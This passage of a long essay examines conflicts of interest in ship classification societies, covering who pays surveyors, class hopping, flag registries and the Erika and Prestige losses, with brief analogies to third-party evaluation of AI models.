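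The committee in London began to worry about bribes. From about 1850 it paid surveyors well to keep moving between ports. Henry Boolds started in London in 1855 on £150 a year, then went to Newcastle, Greenock, North Shields and Newcastle again, with a rise each time. He finished on £700, when the average man earned £56. Committee members also toured the ports to check on the surveyors. At Stockton in 1852 they noted that the surveyor's £100 a year was too little to support his position. Jones takes this as a hint that he might accept bribes if he weren't paid more.

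In 1855 the society decided to replace David Crighton, its surveyor at Dundee for twenty-one years, with someone with the skills of a modern shipwright. More than fifty local shipowners met to defend him, and his defenders insisted that he had never taken a bribe, but the society still replaced him. An insurer could have taken the shipowners' loyalty as a sign that Crighton was fair or that he was lenient, since they might have supported either kind of surveyor.

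Jones has much more evidence that bribery was possible and suspected than that it happened. Jones also sees a drawback in rotating surveyors between ports: they stayed outside the life of the ports, and the society made less use of local expertise just as northern yards were taking up steam and iron. Rotation directly addresses the familiarity threat, but it doesn't change who pays the society.

### The shipowner becomes the customer

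In 1801 builders still paid nothing for a listing. Responsibility for paying later passed to the shipowner, or to the yard for a new ship. Okere (2007), in *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*, says that insurers stepped back and owners began to deal with the societies directly, but doesn't date the change. It had probably begun by 1861, when shipowners, managers and others in Genoa founded the Italian society now called RINA. One attraction of the new society was that it cut the cost of classification to about a third of what Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas charged, which would have mattered most to whoever was paying.

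Insurers had little reason to object, because they no longer paid for the survey and could still require a ship to be classed, even by a particular society, before covering it. But the society's income now came from shipowners, whose ships it might have to refuse to class.

Bureau Veritas dates from 1828. West Pacific Marine's *The Evolution of Classification Societies* lists those that followed RINA: the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) in 1862, Det Norske Veritas (DNV) in Norway in 1864, Germanischer Lloyd in Germany in 1867 and ClassNK in Japan in 1899. Besides safety, RINA's founders wanted a national register for the fleet of a newly united Italy, and ClassNK's wanted to develop Japanese shipping and shipbuilding. An institution meant to develop its country's shipping has a reason to help ships pass inspection, whoever pays its fees.

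The public also came to rely on class. In 1874 Lloyd's Register made it a condition of class that a loaded ship keep a minimum height of hull above the water. The owners of one steamer sued the society for suspending the ship's classification, and lost in 1878. The judge held that the society owed its chief duty to the public who travelled and sent goods in classed ships, not to shipowners. In 1890 Parliament made the rule law and authorised the society and two others to check ships against it on the state's behalf, while shipowners remained the society's customers.

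More than a century later, the societies were still defending this arrangement. In Marine Link's *What Should be the Role of Class?* (2003), ABS president Robert Somerville acknowledged the constant criticism of societies for invoicing shipowners, but said it was "immaterial to us who pays". He was more concerned about who chooses the society, complaining that shipyards played one off against another to save 250 tons of steel on a tanker weighing some 38,000 tons.

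The societies have long tried to limit that kind of bargaining by agreeing on standards. An international convention in 1930 urged them to apply the same standards of strength, and RINA hosted their first conference in 1939. After a second conference in 1955, seven societies founded IACS on 11 September 1968. Its members' rules now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022).

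### What a society does for one ship

Suppose a Greek company orders a tanker from a Korean yard and plans to register it in the Bahamas. The classification society it chooses already has rules for tankers, based on research and years of classing other ships (IACS, 2022). IACS members have also agreed on some requirements that they all include in their rules. Published rules are a kind of advice, but they create little conflict of interest because every yard gets the same advice.

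The yard sends its plans to the society, which checks them against the rules. Among other things, the rules set scantlings, the dimensions of the parts of the ship's structure. If the yard has drawn a plate 14 millimetres thick and the rule requires 16, the society tells the yard how to fix the fault by pointing it out. It would be odd to call that consulting. But if the yard asks how it could keep the thinner plate and the society's engineer suggests moving a frame, he will be approving his own idea when the revised plans come back.

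The societies do little to separate these two kinds of comment in their marketing. On its page of classification services, Lloyd's Register offers design appraisal by experts who can help a client streamline design and construction, as well as software for analysing a ship's structure. Such software can keep a yard from submitting a poor design, but if the yard and the society rely on the same program, both could miss a problem because of an error in it.

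Next the society's surveyors go to the yard to check that the ship matches the approved plans. They also visit the makers of the steel, the engine and other key parts, and attend the sea trials. Some informal coaching is hard to avoid, because when a surveyor rejects a weld, the foreman will want to know what would pass.

If a ship meets the society's rules, the society issues a certificate of class. Modern ships are usually either in class or out of it, whereas the old registers graded them. IACS says the certificate attests only to compliance with the society's own rules and is not a warranty that the ship is safe or seaworthy.

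After that, the tanker has a survey every year. The second or third of these is a larger intermediate survey, and every five years the ship needs a full survey to renew its class. All three kinds of survey become more rigorous as the ship ages, according to Lloyd's Register's *Class Societies Roles & Responsibilities* (2014). Between surveys, the owner has to maintain the ship and report any damage that might affect its class.

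When a surveyor finds a badly corroded frame, the society can impose a condition of class, a repair that the owner must make by a deadline to keep the certificate. Some societies call this a "recommendation", but an owner who ignores it may lose class. Anthropic, by contrast, risks only METR's good opinion if it ignores METR's recommendations. Lloyd's Register uses a separate category, memoranda, for notes meant to assist the owner. An outsider reading a ship's file would need to know whether the society's advice was a condition of keeping the certificate or only a note to help the owner.

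Before it can sail, the tanker also needs statutory certificates showing that it complies with international and national law. The Bahamas can do the surveys itself or, as the European Commission (2023) describes, delegate them to the society as a recognised organisation. Much of this work overlaps with the class survey, which a flag state may accept as evidence for a statutory certificate. If the society withdraws class, it tells the flag state, which generally cancels the statutory certificates for the ship's construction and equipment. The same surveyor may therefore apply both the society's rules and Bahamian law during one visit, on a ship whose owner is the society's customer and may also buy its advice.

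### DNV's two trades

DNV openly sells both classification and advice. It describes itself as the world's leading classification society and, in the same sentence, as "a recognized advisor for the maritime sector". Its current list of services includes classification, certification, inspection and verification, as well as advisory work, software and training.

DNV's *Statement of Impartiality* sets out how the group means to keep the two jobs apart. Employees must act impartially and disclose any interest that others might think affects DNV's decisions. The company monitors its business for conflicts of interest and documents how it handles them. It also promises not to offer advice or design work alongside classification or certification where doing both would create such a conflict.

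The statement's effect depends on what counts as a conflict, which DNV leaves to its internal policies. Those policies may be strict, but an insurer who reads the statement can't tell whether DNV would class a tanker after its advisers had helped to choose the hull design. European Accreditation quotes a plainer rule for certifiers of management systems, which bans consultancy.

DNV appears to take a broad view of what might threaten impartiality. Its *AI Assistant Terms and Conditions* warns website visitors that DNV cannot guarantee that the chatbot's answers meet its impartiality requirements. If a chatbot trained on public web pages needs that warning, a consultant who has spent a month with a client's engineers surely poses a greater risk to impartiality.

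Some advisory work is much less troubling than that. Lloyd's Register sells voyage-planning software through its OneOcean business, according to Greek Shipping Awards' *Lloyd's Register*. Class rules don't generally cover how a crew operates a ship, so a surveyor checking the hull is not reviewing a colleague's route. The software still gives the society more revenue to lose if it offends the owner. Advice on a new ship's structure creates the same financial interest, and the society also has to judge the structure it advised on.

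### The case for doing both, and a proposal to split the societies

The societies present advice as part of their purpose. IACS calls them advisers to the shipping industry who share what they have learned from research and experience, and gives the example of ships that run on alternative fuels. Designers of these ships need someone to assess unfamiliar risks before there is a long record of accidents to learn from. Lloyd's Register promises that its advisers will guide clients beyond what the rules outline.

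The best practical example may be an emergency service that Hans Payer of Germanischer Lloyd described to Marine Link in 2003. The society kept computer models of subscribers' ships, so if one ran aground or broke a plate, the society's engineers could quickly estimate the hull's remaining strength and how much oil might escape, and advise the crew on how to shift the ballast.

The organisations making these arguments sell the advice, though the history gives the arguments some support. Lloyd's Register wrote better rules for iron ships and diesel engines because its surveyors talked to the people building them. But it could learn from Rudolf Diesel without designing an engine for him and then certifying it. The societies make a good case for keeping certifiers in close contact with builders, and a weaker one for letting a society certify a ship it has advised on.

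Shipowners don't always want a partner, either. Somerville of ABS said in 2003 that many owners saw class as an intrusive watchdog and put off repairs for as long as they could. "The concept of class as a partner is dead," he said. If the industry wanted a policeman instead, he argued, it should give the societies the power to enforce their rules.

That same year Greece and the Bahamas asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, to consider separating the two roles. According to Okere, they argued that a society should work either privately for owners and yards or publicly for flag states, and they suggested that the IMO take over the public work. Okere thought this ideal in principle but nearly impossible, because flag states had delegated the work to draw on the societies' expertise. As a fallback, the societies could train flag states' own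 staff over a set period and then act as their consultants, with fewer delegated powers, but Okere doubted that this would be practical either.

The proposal would have stopped a society from serving both an owner and a government on the same ship. It would not have resolved the separate conflict between coaching and certifying, because the society could still have advised the owner how to repair a corroded frame and then renewed the ship's class based on that repair.

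## Does competition among flags and certifiers do more harm than the double role?

A society that gave no advice would still have a reason to be lenient with shipowners, because an owner who dislikes its demands can take the ship to another society. The owner can also choose which country's laws the society enforces.

### Choosing a flag

The Greek company could register its tanker in the Bahamas because the Bahamas runs an open registry, which accepts ships with owners of any nationality. Critics call such a registry a flag of convenience. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, and requires that state to control the ship effectively. States vary widely in how they carry out these duties, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, by the British defence think tank RUSI. The three leading open registries, Panama, Liberia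 and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity.

Shipowners often choose a flag for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the 1920s, American ships registered in Panama could keep serving alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. After the Second World War, American tanker owners wanted lower taxes and cheaper crews. Devanney (2006) writes in *The Tankship Tromedy* that American crews cost two or three times as much as foreign ones. *Flag state performance*, by the ITF, the international federation of transport unions, also lists less vigorous regulation as an attraction.

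A registry charges fees, so it earns more by attracting more ships. Some governments hire a company to run their registry. A private firm in the United Arab Emirates runs Gabon's, for example.

Small registries leave nearly all inspection to the classification societies, which already have surveyors in the major ports. A registry authorises several societies, and the owner picks one and pays it. Before the war owners had less choice, because British ships generally went to Lloyd's Register, American ships to ABS and Norwegian ships to DNV. Liberia had no national society, so the owner of a Liberian ship could shop around. Such an owner chooses both the government responsible for the ship's safety and the private body that inspects the ship on that government's behalf.

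### What a lenient certifier is worth

An owner can save a lot of money by neglecting a ship. The OECD's *Competitive Advantages Obtained by Some Shipowners as a Result of Non-Observance* (1996) gives the example of an ageing bulk carrier that could carry 30,000 tonnes. In 1994 it cost $3,250 a day to run at the lowest level that met international standards, and $2,750 at the lowest level that kept it trading. The difference was $182,500 a year, about 13 per cent of the usual running cost.

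Suppose the owner of this ship is comparing two societies. The strict one charges $30,000 a year and makes the owner meet the standard, which leaves the ship with a 2 per cent chance of detention in port each year. The lenient one charges $20,000 and overlooks anything that doesn't stop the ship, which leaves it with a 40 per cent chance. These fees and chances are invented, but the OECD estimated that one detention of about thirty hours cost roughly $20,600 in lost income and repairs.

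| Cost per year | Strict society | Lenient society |
|---|---|---|
| Running and maintaining the ship | $1,186,250 | $1,003,750 |
| Society's fee | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of detention | $400 | $8,200 |
| Total | $1,216,650 | $1,031,950 |

The lenient society saves the owner about $185,000 a year, and almost none of that comes from its lower fee. Nearly nine detentions a year would cancel out the saving on upkeep.

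This exaggerates a society's power, since the running costs include things that no surveyor controls. But even if leniency saved the owner only a fifth as much on upkeep, the saving would still be several times the extra cost of detention. A longer loss of income would change this, because the ship earned $12,000 a day and about fifteen days without work would wipe out a year's savings.

### Leaving a strict society

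An owner who starts with a strict society can switch later. If a surveyor finds corroded frames and makes their repair a condition of class, the owner may look for another society that will accept the ship as it is. People in shipping call this class hopping. The Erika, a tanker that sank off France in 1999, had been with four societies at different times.

The OECD's *The Cost to Users of Substandard Shipping* (2001) points out that strict classification societies lose revenue when shipowners move to more lenient ones. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) had agreed not to take a ship from one another until its owner had dealt with outstanding demands. But another 46 organisations outside IACS offered classification, and they would accept ships that an IACS member had suspended. These organisations classed about half of the world's ships, though only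 7 per cent of its tonnage.

Counting the ships that switch societies would understate the problem. Devanney describes an owner complaining to an inflexible surveyor's boss, and changing societies only if that doesn't work. Surveyors know owners can do this, so some probably give way before anyone complains, and the ship stays with the same society.

Competition was causing trouble long before open registries became common. In 1873 the secretary of Lloyd's Register told a royal commission that if Lloyd's Register gave a ship built in the colonies eight years in class, Bureau Veritas would give it nine, and if Lloyd's Register gave ten, Bureau Veritas would give eleven. He had an obvious interest in blaming a competitor, but he also admitted that Lloyd's Register had made concessions.

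### What port inspectors find

If choice always drove standards down, the large open registries should have terrible records. Their records in European ports are mostly decent. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers inspections in most of Europe and Canada. These are its figures for some large and some notorious flags from 2023 to 2025, with the detention rates worked out from them:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
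|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The White List sets a modest standard. To get on it, a flag must have a detention record that shows with reasonable confidence that its rate is under 7 per cent. Panama qualifies even though inspectors detain its ships more often than average. The average was 4.18 per cent in 2025, well above its level before the pandemic.

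Still, inspectors detained ships from Cameroon about ten times as often as ships from the Marshall Islands. One likely reason is that a big registry has much more to lose from a bad reputation than a registry with a hundred old ships. A ship can join the Paris MoU's low-risk category, which brings fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the White List. If Liberia admitted enough bad ships to lose its place on that list, thousands of customers would lose the chance to qualify.

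These rates don't isolate the effect of the flag. General cargo ships fail far more often than gas carriers, and registries attract different kinds of ship. Ports also differ in how often they detain ships. The US Coast Guard detained ships only 77 times in 8,999 safety examinations in 2025, less than 1 per cent, and ships calling at American ports are unlikely to be five times as safe.

Casualties measure harm more directly, but the evidence on them is thinner. The OECD's 2001 report named Venezuela, Belize, Honduras and Ecuador among the flags with the worst casualty records. None of the three leading open registries was on that list. The report also cited European figures showing that ships over twenty years old made up 77 per cent of the tankers lost between 1992 and early 1999. A registry full of old ships would therefore look dangerous even if it supervised them fairly well.

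The Paris MoU's figures on societies are more relevant to the double role. They cover only detentions involving faults for which inspectors hold the society responsible. DNV had 26 of these in 18,350 inspections over the three years, or about one in 700. Lloyd's Register had 25 in 11,729. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273, and organisations listed as "other" had 35 in 342, about one in ten.

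DNV and Lloyd's Register both sell advice, yet they are among the best certifiers, which suggests that advice is not the main thing that corrupts certificates. That doesn't show that advice is harmless, because careful owners tend to choose well-known certifiers and would probably have good ships anyway. But advice seems unlikely to explain why the worst certifiers are so much worse than DNV.

### Customers who care about the certificate

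Detention by itself is a weak punishment, as the bulk carrier's owner found. Repeated detentions can be much more expensive, because the ship may be banned from the region's ports. The Paris MoU issued 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 of them for multiple detentions.

Insurers can make it harder for shipowners to switch classification societies. Skuld's *Liability of classification societies* describes the marine insurer's rules, which require a ship to stay in class with a society Skuld approves and forbid changing societies without Skuld's consent. An owner who wants to switch to avoid a repair then has to explain the move to the insurer.

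Charterers, who hire ships to carry cargo, can deprive a ship of all its income by refusing to hire it. After the Erika sank, the gap in charter rates widened between tankers that oil companies had approved and older, single-hulled ones. This gives owners a commercial reason to want a respected certificate and can make societies compete for a reputation for strictness.

But insurers and charterers are not reliable enforcers. The OECD found in 2001 that insurers had become less selective when business was poor, and had covered owners of clearly substandard ships. Some insurers asked only for proof that a ship was in class, which doesn't help if the classification society is unreliable. Charterers also like cheap freight. In 1996 the OECD predicted a two-tier market in which responsible owners would have access to most charterers and routes and other owners would have access to fewer, and the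 port records from 2025 look much like this.

### Tankers that carry sanctioned oil

The "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry oil from Russia, Iran and other countries despite sanctions, shows what can happen when owners no longer need respectable customers. S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had violated Western sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, up from 591 in April 2025. They were 20 years old on average.

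When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, a Russian state company, from its registry, they quickly moved to Gabon's. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019 and has announced that it will stop accepting tankers and bulk carriers over fifteen years old. According to RUSI, smaller registries, including those of Cameroon, Comoros and Tanzania, have taken in ships that others expelled. Those three flags have the worst records on the Paris MoU's Black List.

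Some owners don't use a real registry, and an owner with a convincing forgery doesn't need even a lenient certifier. AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges* reports on a note circulated by IMO staff in early 2026, which found that 356 of those ships had no recognised classification society. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified more than 36 fake websites, some impersonating registries and classification societies, that Russian and Iranian shadow tankers were probably using.

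Port inspectors miss many of these ships. The Paris MoU warns that some pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside its inspection system.

European governments have begun to stop shadow-fleet tankers at sea. A warship may board a ship that it suspects of having no nationality, including one under a false flag. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish research institute PISM, counts more than a dozen tankers detained in EU waters in 2025 and 2026. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* reports that more owners turned to Russia's own registry as weak registries closed and false flags became riskier. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* counts 69 tankers that did so in eight months. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that switching to Russian registration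 removes European states' best legal ground for acting against the ships.

So pressure on registries narrowed the owners' choices until they turned to a government that wanted the oil shipped. This is an extreme case, because these owners are mainly avoiding sanctions rather than repair costs. But an ordinary owner with a rusty ship can use the same small registries.

### Devanney's auction

Jack Devanney left the MIT faculty for the tanker business and spent about thirty years buying, building and running very large ships. He argues that classification societies and flag states compete for the business of the shipowners and yards they are supposed to regulate, and depend on their money. "It is not regulation; it's an auction," he writes. He believes this has made tankers steadily worse since the Second World War.

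He traces the problem to the shipowners' register of 1799, which gave nearly every ship the top grade, and to the merger of 1834, after which Lloyd's Register was to get most of its income from shipowners' survey fees. In 1960 the society relaxed its rules on the thickness of a ship's structure and almost abolished its limits on tank size, and the other societies soon did the same.

Devanney objects both that the owner pays the society and that the owner can switch to another one. He says that, to the extent the system ever worked, it was because most big maritime countries had one dominant society. Owners still paid for their surveys, but they had few alternatives if they disliked the result. On this account, owners' ability to switch societies did more damage than the fact that they paid for their surveys.

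The port records count against the strongest version of Devanney's view, that a classification society can't be strict if shipowners choose and pay it. Owners choose and pay both DNV and the Bulgarian Register, yet the two have very different records. Devanney also dismisses the Marshall Islands flag as "meaningless fabric", though he says he initiated it, in a failed attempt to get American naval protection for his ships during the Iran–Iraq War. The Paris MoU now ranks that flag three places above the United Kingdom's, although inspectors detain British ships slightly less often.

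However, these records can't settle Devanney's main complaint, which is about the rules themselves. If every society accepts a thinner plate, a ship built with that plate complies, and a port inspector has no reason to detain it. Devanney wants port inspectors to go inside the tanks and look for problems that class surveys miss.

Thinner steel could also result from better engineering that shows where a ship doesn't need the extra weight, so it is hard to tell from the steel alone whether competition has lowered standards. ABS's Robert Somerville complained about yards bargaining over steel, which gives Devanney some support. Devanney's evidence from older ships is weaker. He notes that a group of Standard Oil's tankers from before the First World War lasted 36 years on average, but he leaves out the ships lost at sea, which makes the old fleet look better than it was.

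### Would it help to ban advice?

A ban on advice would leave most of the harm described in this section in place. Neither society in the bulk carrier example gave the owner any advice, so under a ban the owner would still have $182,500 to save and would still be free to leave. A ban also wouldn't stop a small registry from accepting ships that Panama had expelled, or make a lenient society inspect a corroded frame more carefully.

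A ban would still help in one way, because a society that sold no advice would have less to lose by insisting on a repair.

In shipping, competition appears to do more harm than the double role, at least among the harms that port inspectors can see. Inspectors find broken fire doors and corroded steel, but they are much less likely to find a weakness in a design that a classification society first suggested and then approved. Limiting the shipowner's choice of society would not remove that risk.

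## What do casualty investigations show about certifiers that also advise?

A shipwreck can expose weaknesses that port inspectors miss, because investigators can compare the classification society's survey reports with the repair yard's invoices and sometimes with the steel itself. The records of three losses, the tankers Erika and Prestige and the American cargo ship El Faro, contain a good deal about missed corrosion and weak supervision but very little about advice.

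### The Erika's ballast tanks

The tanker Erika broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999, eighteen days after the Italian classification society RINA had finished surveying it. The ship was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, much of which polluted several hundred kilometres of French coast.

The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by France's permanent commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), traces the loss to corrosion in the two No. 2 tanks, one on each side of the hull forward of the middle. In the early 1990s, the ship's owners began using these tanks for ballast, the seawater that steadies an empty ship. Seawater corrodes steel that oil would protect. Heated cargo in the neighbouring tanks added to the corrosion by causing condensation, and the protective coating had almost disappeared.

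Bureau Veritas, the third of the ship's four societies, knew about the problem. In 1993 measurements showed that some vital structural parts had lost 10 per cent or more of their thickness. In April 1997 Bureau Veritas found losses of up to 19 per cent in the No. 2 tanks, judged their condition unacceptable and required new steel in the worst places.

Panship, the ship's Italian manager, then approached RINA about a transfer. In February 1998 a RINA surveyor spent two days aboard in a Turkish port. The deck plating had holes in it and had lost between 18 and 68 per cent of its thickness. Frames had cracked in the No. 2 tanks, and the ladders were so corroded that the tanks were hard to inspect. The surveyor could not properly inspect the starboard tank, which later collapsed. He reported that the ship was unacceptable without major repairs and drew up a preliminary list of them.

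RINA had told a prospective customer that its ship was not good enough, so RINA was not being lenient at this point. Panship dropped its plan to transfer the ship in March.

The surveyor's list is also the closest thing to coaching in the Erika's history. RINA said what needed fixing and later judged whether the yard had fixed it. CPEM does criticise how the work was planned, but on the grounds that the owner, yard and society should have settled the list only after a thorough inspection of the ballast tanks. Planning for a survey of this kind should begin almost a year ahead, and there wasn't time.

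The Erika's certificate from Bureau Veritas was valid only until 4 June 1998. Bureau Veritas extended it by a few days so that the ship could reach a repair yard at Bijela, in Montenegro. RINA took over on 24 June and carried out the special survey, the most rigorous kind, while the yard did the repairs. According to The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*, the yard replaced more than 100 tonnes of steel.

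CPEM found several faults in this work. A contractor approved by RINA measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which was too few for a ship of that size. RINA's surveyor was not always present during the repairs. A piece of new deck plate recovered from the wreck was 12 millimetres thick, although the original plate had been 16. The yard's drawing gave the wrong thickness, but RINA's own report correctly recorded the thinner steel. CPEM called the work at Bijela a decisive factor in the loss, because thinner plates, badly placed cuts or poor welds could have concentrated stress and started cracks.

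RINA gave the repaired ship its highest class, and the ship met the usual standard for hull strength. Its section modulus, a measure of how well the whole hull resists bending, exceeded the minimum for an old ship by 5.5 per cent amidships and by 3.4 per cent in the part that later failed. CPEM's engineers calculated that the ship, as measured in 1998, could have withstood the storm if all the parts of its structure had still been firmly joined.

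That condition was crucial because a deck panel that would normally buckle at a stress of 155 megapascals would buckle at 43 if one of the stiffeners beneath it had come loose. The engineers did not think this had happened to the deck, but the same reasoning applied to the wall between the cargo and the ballast tank. A ship could therefore meet the rules on average thickness and still be dangerous because a few welds had corroded.

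### What RINA saw three weeks before the loss

RINA carried out the Erika's 1999 annual survey in two parts. In August its surveyor in Genoa checked the engine and the system that keeps explosive gas out of the cargo tanks, but nobody inspected the ballast tanks until the ship reached Augusta, in Sicily, on 22 November.

The surveyor there found the coating in poor condition, a corroded ladder, and thinning in the stiffeners under the deck of the No. 2 tanks. He did not measure how much steel was left. RINA told the owner to have the measurements taken by January, and extended the ship's certificates to the end of that month. CPEM thought it worrying that a routine annual survey had led to such a demand. It concluded that the surveyor could have given the starboard tank only a cursory inspection.

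RINA also restored the ship's full deadweight, the total weight of cargo, fuel and stores it may carry, to 37,283 tonnes. Earlier that month the owner had asked for a lower limit of 29,990 tonnes to meet an access restriction, according to The Motorship. Restoring the old figure was probably a formality, but RINA was allowing the ship to load fully while waiting to find out how strong part of the ship was.

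A contractor reportedly came aboard at the next port, Cartagena, to take the measurements but postponed the job because some equipment was missing. Nobody came at Corunna or Dunkirk. The Erika left Dunkirk fully laden on 8 December. Three days later the wall between a cargo tank and the starboard No. 2 tank gave way, oil poured through, and the ship began to list. The ballast tank's frames failed one after another until the side of the ship tore off.

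RINA had therefore known for almost two years that these tanks were a weak point, and it had seen new signs of trouble in November. It could have kept the ship in Augusta until someone had measured the steel. An AI evaluator that found a possible fault in a model already in public use would face a similar choice between asking for more tests by a deadline and withdrawing its approval until it had the results.

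### Payment, haste or a poor view of the tank?

The owner paid RINA to class the ship. It also paid for the audit for the ship's safety management certificate, which RINA issued on behalf of Malta, the flag state. The owner even paid the service company that carried out Malta's own inspection in May 1999.

Yet RINA had been willing to offend Panship. In August 1999, after port inspectors had detained another of Panship's ships, Malta asked RINA to audit the company again. RINA found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend Panship's safety certificate, but Malta did nothing. CPEM thought that events might have turned out differently if Malta had suspended the certificate, since Panship might have had to rework its procedures.

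This counts against the idea that RINA would do anything to keep a client. But RINA was stricter in August, when the decision was Malta's, than in November, when it was extending its own certificate of class. It also trusted a manager to arrange urgent measurements just after finding that manager's safety system seriously deficient. The surveyor in Augusta may not have known about the audit, in which case RINA failed to give him findings he needed.

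CPEM says that the economics of such ships limited what classification societies could do. Freight rates for heavy fuel oil were too low to cover an old tanker's costs unless the owner cut maintenance drastically, so a society that insisted on proper repairs might have forced the ship out of service. CPEM does not accuse RINA of favouring a customer.

The limits of inspection explain more about why inspectors missed the Erika's structural problem. Port inspectors examined the ship at least once a year from 1996, and oil companies inspected it seven times in its final year. None of them checked the structure inside the ballast tanks, usually because the ship was loading or unloading. These inspectors were independent of RINA and most had no reason to please the owner, but they couldn't see the problem from outside the tanks, which only the crew and the classification societies had entered.

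Access to the ship was necessary to find the corrosion, but it didn't guarantee a strict judgement. While RINA's surveyor was in Augusta, an inspector for BP Amoco also visited the ship. He saw from the records that the 1998 measurements showed losses of up to 26 per cent in the No. 2 tanks, and he noted that the master had described rust breaking off in patches. He refused approval until the owner fixed a list of faults, many of them unrelated to the hull. RINA's surveyor had much better access and found nothing that should affect the ship's class.

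### RINA's version

RINA published its own preliminary findings in April 2000. According to Marine Link's *RINA Report Spreads Blame In Ship's Loss* (2000), the society believed that a crack had started in the hull below the waterline and that the crew and managers had mishandled it for eighteen hours. It also blamed the ship's loading, the heated cargo, bad weather on recent voyages and earlier repairs. RINA said it had "substantially complied" with the rules and that owners and managers were responsible for maintenance.

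The two accounts agree that the hull failed piece by piece rather than simply snapping under too great a load, but they disagree about why. CPEM calculated that the loading, course and speed had not been decisive, and that by the last hours the ship was in such a state that nothing could have saved it. Its calculations left out the stresses caused by heating the cargo, so they did not fully test that part of RINA's explanation. RINA's suggestion that the crack might date from the repairs doesn't clear RINA, since its surveyor had supervised them.

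People in the industry were unimpressed. *RINa clears itself*, in The Motorship, quotes some as saying, "It is not up to the crew to save the ship." Intertanko, an association of tanker owners, complained that every report so far had come from an interested party. It suggested an independent enquiry, possibly by IACS, though IACS would have had to criticise either one of its own members or the standards that member had followed.

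Experts appointed by the French courts later concluded that the corrosion was well beyond what a classification society should accept and that RINA should have been able to detect it in 1999, according to *ERIKA* (2024), a summary of the case by the marine insurer ITIC. The courts held RINA liable.

### Knowledge that stayed with other societies

The Erika was one of eight ships that a Japanese yard built to the same design between 1974 and 1976. They were about 1,000 tonnes lighter than comparable tankers, and most of them had structural problems. Stiffeners came away from the deck of one ship in 1986 and again in 1991, and the deck of another buckled in 1990.

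According to CPEM's list of the eight ships, ClassNK had classed six of them at one time or another, and Bureau Veritas and ABS three each, so these societies were in a position to notice the pattern. RINA had classed only the Erika. The societies did not share what they knew about the sister ships, and RINA had not looked for it, Marine Link reported.

A surveyor who had seen stiffeners come loose on a sister ship would have known where to look on the Erika. But the classification societies gained that knowledge by inspecting ships, and they could have sent most of it to RINA in a file.

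RINA sold advice through an emergency service like Germanischer Lloyd's. Panship, which managed the Erika, had subscribed for three other ships but not for the Erika. RINA was therefore both certifier and adviser to the same manager, though not on the ship that sank.

The emergency plan aboard the Erika nevertheless named RINA as technical adviser. Panship told RINA about the ship's list and cracks on 11 December but apparently did not ask for help. Given CPEM's view of the ship's condition, help at that stage would probably not have saved it, although better information might have alerted the French authorities sooner. CPEM had investigated a society's failure as a certifier, yet it recommended that all societies give more advice by setting up emergency services of this kind.

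### The Prestige

The Prestige was a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas and classed by ABS. On 13 November 2002, in a storm off north-western Spain, its starboard side gave way and the ship listed heavily. The master flooded tanks on the port side to bring it upright, which put more strain on the hull. Spain refused the ship shelter and had tugs take it out to sea, where it broke in two on 19 November and lost most of its 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil.

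ABS had carried out a special survey in Guangzhou, China, in 2001, when a yard replaced corroded steel, and an annual survey in Dubai in May 2002. The ship was in class and its papers were in order when its side failed.

The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Prestige Report* considers many possible sources of weakness in the ship, including corrosion, fatigue, bottom damage, knocks from other ships during oil transfers, excessive stress during cargo handling, and the replacement of old steel with new. New plates can weaken a ship if the join with the old structure concentrates stress, and CPEM had warned after the Erika that very extensive repairs could do more harm than good. If that happened to the Prestige, a repair meant to keep the ship in class would have contributed to its loss.

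That would be an example of self-review only if ABS had proposed the repair, rather than requiring sound steel and checking the result.

ABS had certified the ship and the Bahamas had relied on ABS's work, so both had reason to stress Spain's refusal to shelter it. Spain, which later sued ABS in the United States and lost, also had reason to stress the ship's condition.

Spain's refusal to shelter the ship may well have turned the damage into a disaster, since salvors in a sheltered bay might have pumped the oil into another tanker. But the starboard side had already failed by then, so the refusal can't explain why a ship that had passed a survey six months earlier was damaged this way. ABS could have missed a weakness even if Spain was wrong to send the ship away.

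### El Faro and inspection on the government's behalf

El Faro, a 40-year-old American cargo ship, sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. The ship was enrolled in the US Coast Guard's Alternate Compliance Program, under which a classification society, in this case ABS, carries out most of the inspections the Coast Guard would otherwise do itself. The Coast Guard was still supposed to check ABS's work.

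The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, put the captain's decisions first among the causes in its 2017 report. He did not steer far enough from the hurricane, relied on outdated weather information and called the crew together too late. Seawater entered a hold through an open hatch, the ship leaned to one side, and the engine lost oil pressure and stopped. More water then came in through ventilation openings. The board also blamed the company's poor oversight.

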